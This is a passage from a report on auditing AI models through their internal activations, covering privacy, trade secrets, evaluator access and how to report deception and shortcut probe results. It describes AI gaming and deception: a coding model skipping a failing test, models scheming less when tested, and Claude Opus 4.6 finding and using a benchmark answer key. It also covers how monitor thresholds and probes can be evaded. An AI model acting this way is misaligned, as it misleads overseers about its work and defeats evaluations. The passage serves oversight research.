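An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand. A verifier would then repeat the work inside a trusted execution environment with a fixed limit on computing, perhaps one day on one H100 chip, and publish the result, whether pass or fail. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler tests are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible on models above 400 billion.

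Publishing failures and not letting the developer set the thresholds are good ideas, but the minimum AUROC of 0.95 for the probe is not very demanding. If the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe at that minimum detects only half of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The minimum draws on the published results of the 2025 deception probe, which did little better than chance on models trained to lie.

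The verifier would follow the developer's published code and so could repeat the developer's mistakes. For example, rerunning the code released with that probe would have reproduced both its headline figure and the apparent error in its threshold.

A larger problem is that the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can test on held-out examples. This includes the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests but excludes the claim that it has no hidden objective. The pilot could therefore improve the evidence for claims that behavioural tests already support fairly well, while leaving out the claims that motivated it.

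### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Activations can reveal facts about users, such as their occupation. They can also reveal the text itself, because anyone with the embedding table can match the list of numbers that represents a token at the bottom of the network to its word. A company that stores activations alongside account details is therefore probably storing personal data.

The Digital Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and must not keep it longer than that purpose requires. Both rules are hard to reconcile with an investigator's wish to keep everything in case it matters later.

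Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and replies once it has answered. A replay log would break such a contract just as stored activations would, because it contains the same text. The company has several ways to keep some evidence:

| Remedy | What the company keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score and delete | Probe scores, if the contract allows them | Nobody can check the scores or run a better probe later |
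| Sampling | Full records for a few consenting customers | Most disputed responses are missing, and customers who consent may differ from the rest |
| Short retention | A replay log for 30 days, for example | A complaint on day 31 comes too late |
| Customer custody | Software settings, the hidden system prompt and a fingerprint of the text | The customer can lose or withhold the text |

Customer custody would suit the dispute over the patch. The customer would keep the bug report, the patch and a random number that the company mixed into the fingerprint to stop anyone from guessing a short prompt. If something went wrong, the customer would give the text and the number to an auditor, who would check them against the fingerprint and replay the run. The company would still need to keep the model's weights and any batch information needed for the replay.

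This works because the customer wants an investigation. Someone who had used the model to plan a cyberattack would want to delete the text. To deal with misuse, a provider needs to either monitor use live or keep some of the text itself, and customers who cannot accept either may have to run a model on their own machines.

### Trade secrets

Activations can also reveal part of the model. Suppose an outsider has a model's last-layer activations, a list of 8,192 numbers for each token, and the model's exact score for every possible next token. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a list, so each list gives one equation for the 8,192 unknown weights behind a given token's score. With 8,192 sufficiently different lists, about as many as in eight responses of 1,000 tokens each, the outsider can solve for all the weights in the prediction head, or about 819 million weights for a vocabulary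 of 100,000 tokens. Rounding would make the answer approximate, and the deeper layers would be much harder to recover. A competitor could also use activations to train an imitation.

Laws usually limit who may see the evidence. Under California's SB 53, developers can redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The incident reports they send to the state are exempt from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents to the legislature and the governor each year.

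The Commission's rules protect secrets while letting an accused company examine the case against it. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential and have security procedures. If the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine, the company receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. They cannot be the company's employees, and they must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends.

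These restrictions leave few people able to find mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released their code for the deception probe, which let other researchers find the apparent error in its threshold. If only a few approved experts had seen the code under confidentiality terms, the error might have gone unnoticed. Proofs that hide the weights could let more people check that a reading is genuine, but they wouldn't show whether the probe works well.

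### Who controls the evidence

A company that monitors its own model chooses the probe, the threshold and the retention period, so it can end up with a clean record without falsifying anything. If it sets its shortcut alarm at 0.95, the customer's patch, which scored 0.91, doesn't trigger it. If it deletes scores below the threshold after a week, nobody can later find out how close the patch came to triggering the alarm. Small changes in the threshold can matter a great deal. With a slightly stricter threshold, the *AgentDecept* probe missed most of the deceptive runs it had previously caught.

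*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the maker of a logging tool, distinguishes evidence, which a stranger can recompute, from "documentation", which only its author can vouch for. It proposes a signed, numbered receipt for each action, which anyone can check with independent software. If receipts 0 and 2 exist but 1 does not, the software reports a gap.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs and traceability, but it does not require that outsiders be able to check the logs without trusting the operator. The post therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act already requires the second kind of record, though the distinction is useful. Numbered receipts also reveal an omission only when a number is missing, and no number is missing if the operator's software never issued a receipt for the action.

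A better safeguard against later changes is for another organisation to hold hashes or encrypted copies of the company's logs. Hashes cost almost nothing, but only copies can replace deleted data, and they create a second place where customers' text could leak. Neither prevents the company from choosing a weak probe, so an outsider should also help to set the threshold and retention period before monitoring starts. This would make it slower to change a probe when the model or the traffic changes, and emergency changes would need an exception that the company has to report afterwards.

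The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that tracks an evaluator's access, because a provider that could see which tests were being run might adapt its model to them. However, this also removes a record that the provider could use to dispute the findings or trace a security breach. In a case that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, but it would have to rely largely on the Commission's account of what the evaluators did. An independent log that neither side could alter might protect both.

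### Watching the model and watching its users

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks read only the prompt, so they mainly monitor what users ask for, while a deception probe monitors what the model does. Both can use the same recording software and even the same activations. Once a company can score every conversation for deception by the model, it needs only new training labels to score the same conversations for a user's politics or health. An employer or a government might ask it to do so.

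A technical barrier is difficult to build because the difference lies in the labels and in how people use the scores, so the main remedy is to limit what the data may be used for. The GDPR generally prevents companies from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The Digital Omnibus similarly allows the AI Office to use information it collects under its new supervisory powers only for the purposes of the AI Act.

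A company could make such limits easier to enforce by publishing a list of the properties it probes for, storing scores about users separately from scores about the model, and having an outsider approve each new probe. Separate storage would make some investigations harder. If a model helped with a cyberattack, investigators would want to know both what the user asked for and whether the model internally represented the request as harmful, so they would need a controlled way to join the two records.

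Users may also want to see their own scores. A stored score for "cyber misuse" linked to a person's account would probably count as personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to obtain such data, with some exceptions. Seeing the score would help a security researcher who had been wrongly flagged, but it would also help an attacker, who could reword a request until the score fell. A company could reduce this risk by disclosing which conversations it flagged and why, without giving exact scores or thresholds, but the researcher would then have less information for challenging the result.

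### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for scheming, warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access. Several US proposals would give evaluators a permanent role, but none is law.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the bill independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill, such as a model evading its developer's control, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

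Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said after such criticism that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

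Two later proposals would place evaluators inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would do this, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would use government evaluators. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

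It is unclear whether any of the three would entitle evaluators to read activations. Working inside a company does not guarantee such access. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI but could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. A law could avoid this problem by adopting the Commission's wording on inspecting and modifying a model's state. It would also need to let evaluators use their own probes and see the replay logs. Otherwise, they could examine only what the company had chosen to measure.

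Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they examine. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator could still worry that it would lose its next contract if it wrote a harsh report. The Commission appoints its own experts and considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a stronger safeguard, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how to read a frontier model's activations, since many of them have worked for the companies that build these models.

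## How should a measurement of internal computation be reported?

Suppose the company has since rebuilt its shortcut probe, and version 3 reads layer 40. A customer asks for a fix to a date-handling bug. The log records the probe version, the layer, and a score of 0.91 at token 212, the last token of the request. The patch that follows skips a failing test. An engineer writes in a report, "Our monitor detected that the model intended to cheat."

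The engineer could be right, but the log entry supports very little of that sentence.

### One log entry, five claims

| Kind | How one might write it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | This build of the model ran on this request and wrote this patch. | A replay log, a commitment made at the time, and a rerun or proof that matches it |
| Reading | Probe v3 gave 0.91 at layer 40, token 212. | The probe's weights and the activation, either stored or regenerated |
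| Meaning | At token 212, the model represented a shortcut. | Error rates on similar traffic, and tests on requests with the same topic and wording that did not lead to shortcuts |
| Cause | That representation made shortcuts more likely on this request. | Many reruns with the probe's direction removed, and many with control directions removed |
| Absence | The model took no other shortcut in this conversation. | The scores at all other tokens, and the share of shortcuts that the probe misses |

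Even the reading claim is ambiguous, so two honest auditors could get different scores from the same entry. "Layer 40" could mean the list before or after that layer's updates. Which token "Token 212" refers to depends on whether the count starts at 0 or 1 and whether it includes the hidden system prompt.

For the meaning claim, the report also has to state what the probe learned to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label such as "honesty" depends on both the direction and the examples used to find it. If the honest examples were also the more formal ones, "formality" would fit just as well. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers should not assign a semantic role to part of a model without matched intervention tests, even if that part affects behaviour and a probe can read information from it. By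 this standard, a meaning claim needs some of the same evidence as a causal claim.

### Words that add a claim

Much of the overstatement in the engineer's sentence comes from two verbs, "detected" and "intended". Several common words have the same effect:

| Word | What it adds | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| detects | There was a shortcut to find. | "scored above its threshold" |
| knows | The model has the information and can use it. | "a probe can read this information at layer 40" |
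| intends | The model had a purpose, and the purpose shaped the patch. | "removing the direction made shortcuts less common", if someone tested this |
| controls | The direction governs the behaviour. | "steering along this direction changed the output" |
| verifies | Someone checked the whole claim. | "a rerun reproduced the score" |
| clean | There was nothing to find. | "no score reached the threshold" |

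Joshi and colleagues found that papers whose wording matched their evidence tended to use verbs that described what a method did, as in "The probe fails on long prompts," rather than what the model did internally. On their one-page checklist, researchers state what they measured, what kind of evidence the method gives, and what kind the claim needs. If the two kinds do not match, they must strengthen the method or weaken the claim. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

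Improving a report's wording is easy, but no one can tell whether a result is good until the company decides what would count as a bad one.

### Deciding in advance what would defeat a claim

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a fault inside a model would require a stable part of the model to point to, predictable effects from changing that part, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current explanations lack these.

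Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this idea into a procedure. The paper, from September, studies models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation used the hint anyway, and paired each kind of favourable result with a control:

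| Favourable result | Innocent explanation | Control that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect. | They matter for any text. | Similar components, equally important in general, carry as much. |
| Copying activations from the answer changes the explanation. | Any foreign activation would change it. | Activations from a run with a different hint change it as much. |
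| A direction predicts the hint, and editing along it changes the explanation. | The model does not use the direction, and the edit has a general effect. | A direction fitted to shuffled labels has an equal effect. |

Eftekharizadeh set two pass criteria for the last of these tests before looking at the test data. The effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the control's effect to that effect had to be below one half. A claim that fails either criterion is "not established" rather than false, because the explanation might depend on the hint through a route nobody tested.

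Shuffled labels were a useful control on Llama-3.2-3B. A direction for the hint fitted the model's activations closely (R² = 0.95), and removing it had more effect than removing a random direction with the same general geometry. Many researchers would have accepted this as a success, but removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one type of intervention. The effect was about 0.05% of what changing the hint itself would do, and the edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem alongside the pass and did not change the rule. That was the right decision, but the rule sets no minimum effect size. A company should add one, since nobody would base a product decision on an effect this small.

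The company can also decide how it will word each possible result before it measures anything. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers wrote a sentence for each possible outcome, including failure, and archived a hash of the sentences and criteria before taking any measurements. All three tests in the first stage failed, and the researchers followed what they had written for that outcome. They used MD5, an old hash function that is weak because people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash. A company with a sceptical auditor should use a stronger function and deposit the hash with someone else.

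*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a useful third outcome to pass and fail. A prediction is "unscoreable" if the instrument or the intervention did not work properly, and the researchers may not later count it as a pass or a fail.

Lin and Liu propose a similar practice for causal claims in papers. Authors would number their assumptions and, for each one, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it. For example, someone who removes a probe's direction assumes that this removes all of the concept. If nothing changes, the concept may be absent, or it may be partly encoded outside that direction.

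### Review that continues after publication

A criterion fixed in advance cannot allow for problems nobody has thought of yet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods behind them made them impossible to compare.

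A proposal from June would create a public platform where researchers attach replications, failed experiments and criticisms to individual claims. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, every claim that rested on it would become doubtful, and people following them would get an alert. This would suit probe v3 well, because the platform could automatically mark the probe's error rates as out of date when the model is updated.

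The paper also sketches A-to-E grades for circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. The grade would reflect how close a circuit is to minimal, with nothing unnecessary in it. A companion checklist has ten items, including evidence that the circuit is sufficient, evidence that it is necessary, and comparisons with null baselines. In the one demonstration, a language model applied the checklist to a toy explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The explanation passed eight items. It failed the other two because it lacked results from several random seeds and an account of what happened when two components were equally good candidates for removal.

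This is a very small trial, and the platform does not exist yet. The tool also checks only whether a text contains evidence for each item, so a confident description of a bad experiment might pass. This is a realistic worry, because an AI auditor in Yoo's study cited readings from the wrong passage almost as often as from the right one.

A single grade could also hide differences between kinds of claim. The log entry might deserve an A as a reading claim and a D as a causal claim. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) recommends publishing, next to any safety figure, how well the records let someone reconstruct each decision, with the weakest part shown separately. Grading the five kinds of claim separately would also show which ones are weak.

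### The original claim beside the restricted one

In *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues deal with a different problem, which is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. For a given behaviour, their paper from May defines

$$\text{evaluation differential} = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{deployment}}$$

where each P is how often the behaviour occurs in that setting. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it does so in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. The claim is false, even though the test seemed to support it.

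To find out whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, an auditor has to rerun the same tasks in settings that resemble real use and compare the results. Averaging more results does not reveal the difference. Over an equal mixture of tests and real use, a model that misbehaves in every test and never in real use has the same average rate of misbehavior as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

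The result is a "restricted claim report", which quotes the original claim beside the version the evidence supports and explains why they differ. It also gives the model version, the scoring method, both kinds of setting, the estimated differential with its uncertainty, and the share of the test the auditor reran. If nobody can estimate the differential, the report must say so.

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the method to three past incidents, using only public reports. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that a question came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The original claim was that the model's score showed its ability at web research, and the method restricts this to a claim about what the model achieved under those test conditions. The reports did not include the matched reruns that the method needs, so these cases show how to word a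 restriction but not how well the measurement works.

A developer could also misuse the method by choosing claims that need little restriction, or by defining "real use" in whatever way makes the differential smallest. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge that definition.

The three proposals fit together because they apply at different times:

| Proposal | When it applies | What it produces | What it has been tried on |
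|---|---|---|---|
| Eftekharizadeh | Before the test data comes in | A pass, or "not established" | Four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | When a result becomes a public claim | The original and restricted claims side by side | Three past incidents, from public reports |
| Lan and colleagues | After publication | A checklist and a grade that can change | One toy explanation |

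There is some tension between setting numerical pass marks and restricting claims. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks because they stop researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. A restricted claim is also weaker, but the reader can see the original claim and what happened to it.

### A one-page report

The form below draws on all three proposals. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends publishing the full scoring setup with any safety score, including versions, thresholds and calibration evidence, so the form includes fields for these. The last row borrows from *Defeater Cards* (2026), a template for recording what would undermine a safety argument, which claim it affects and when it might arise. Every name and number in the right-hand column is invented.

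| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "Our monitor detected that the model intended to cheat." |
| Restricted claim | Probe v3 scored above its alarm threshold before the model wrote a patch that skipped a test. On this request, subtracting the probe's direction halved the rate of shortcuts. Intention: not established. Other shortcuts in the conversation: no claim. |
| Model and version | Coder 7, build 7.2, 80 layers; hash of the weights on file |
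| Point of measurement | Residual stream after layer 40; token 212, counting from 1 and including the system prompt; score 0.91 |
| Instrument and training data | Linear probe v3, threshold 0.88; 4,000 responses, half of them shortcuts; labels from a language model, which matched people's labels on 92% of a sample of 400 |
| Error rates and population | English coding requests from October 2026: false alarms on 100 of 10,000 honest responses (1%); 310 of 500 shortcuts caught (62%) |
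| Controls | 300 pairs of requests with similar topics and wording, where one of each pair led to a shortcut: probe v3 scored that one higher in 243 pairs (81%), and a probe trained on shuffled labels did so in 153 (51%) |
| Interventions | Shortcuts in 1,000 reruns each: 580 with no change, 290 with the probe's direction subtracted, 550 with the shuffled-label direction subtracted; edits of equal size |
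| Untested conditions | Other languages; requests above 8,000 tokens; users trying to evade the probe; later builds |
| Who held the record | The company; an outside body received a hash within the hour; an auditor reran the model and also got 0.91 |
| What would overturn the claim | Reading: another rerun gives a different score. Meaning: the probe ranks fewer than 60% of 300 new pairs correctly. Cause: in a repeat, the control has at least half the effect. Next check: 1 March 2027 |

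Even with these error rates, only about 24% of the probe's alarms are correct if one request in 200 leads to a shortcut. The company knows that this patch contains a shortcut because somebody read it.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the rate of shortcuts by 29 percentage points, compared with 3 for the control direction. The control's effect is about a tenth as large, or a quarter at the upper end of the 95% interval, so the result meets Eftekharizadeh's pass mark. This supports a claim about how the model tends to respond to this request, but it does not show that this particular patch would have been different, and the model still took a shortcut in 29% of the runs with the probe's direction subtracted.

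### Urgency

Forms like this need not slow down urgent safety work much. Most of the fields describe the probe, so the company can fill them in once for each version of the probe and the model. The log can supply the rest automatically. Completing the whole form by hand for every alarm would take too long, because a million requests would produce about 13,000 alarms. Only a disputed or serious case would need thousands of reruns.

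Some planning can save time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes how a laboratory can calculate, before running a benchmark, how much it could learn from a clean result. If the harm in question is rare enough, the laboratory would learn little from any benchmark of feasible size and can spend its time on other evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests listing the claims that matter most to a decision and noting which ones could be dropped without changing it. A company could then leave blank the fields for claims that don't affect the decision.

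The requirements can also rise with the stakes. One possible scale would be:

| Decision | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Send the conversation to a second monitor | The reading, and the probe's error rates on similar traffic |
| Pause an AI agent for an hour | The same, with a review of the transcript during the pause |
| Close a customer's account | A reproduced reading, controls for topic and wording, and a person's review of the text |
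| Tell a regulator that the monitor makes a model safe to release | The whole form, with the main results checked by an outsider |

If the evidence required depended only on the stakes, the company would have to do the most work in an emergency, when it has little time. The requirement should therefore also depend on whether the company can undo the decision and which mistake would be worse. Pausing an agent by mistake usually wastes an hour of work, while releasing a dangerous model by mistake may be impossible to reverse. Pausing can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the agent. The same paper on safety decisions recommends writing down the expected losses from declining or delaying, which would reveal such cases.

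### Ritual

The other objection is that people will fill in the form without thinking. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want their guidelines to cover only minimal requirements.

These replies depend on reviewers having enough time and independence. The last row of the form is probably the easiest to fill with empty words, such as "new evidence may change this assessment". Requiring a number and a date there would let others tell whether the claim had failed. An auditor could also pick a few forms at random and reproduce one figure from each.

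An auditor could also check the company's results over time. If the company had filed 200 forms without a single "failed" or "unscoreable" result, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that its tests were too easy or that it had left some results out. *Located but Not Releasable*, by contrast, reported three failures in its first stage, which is good evidence that its criteria were more than a formality.
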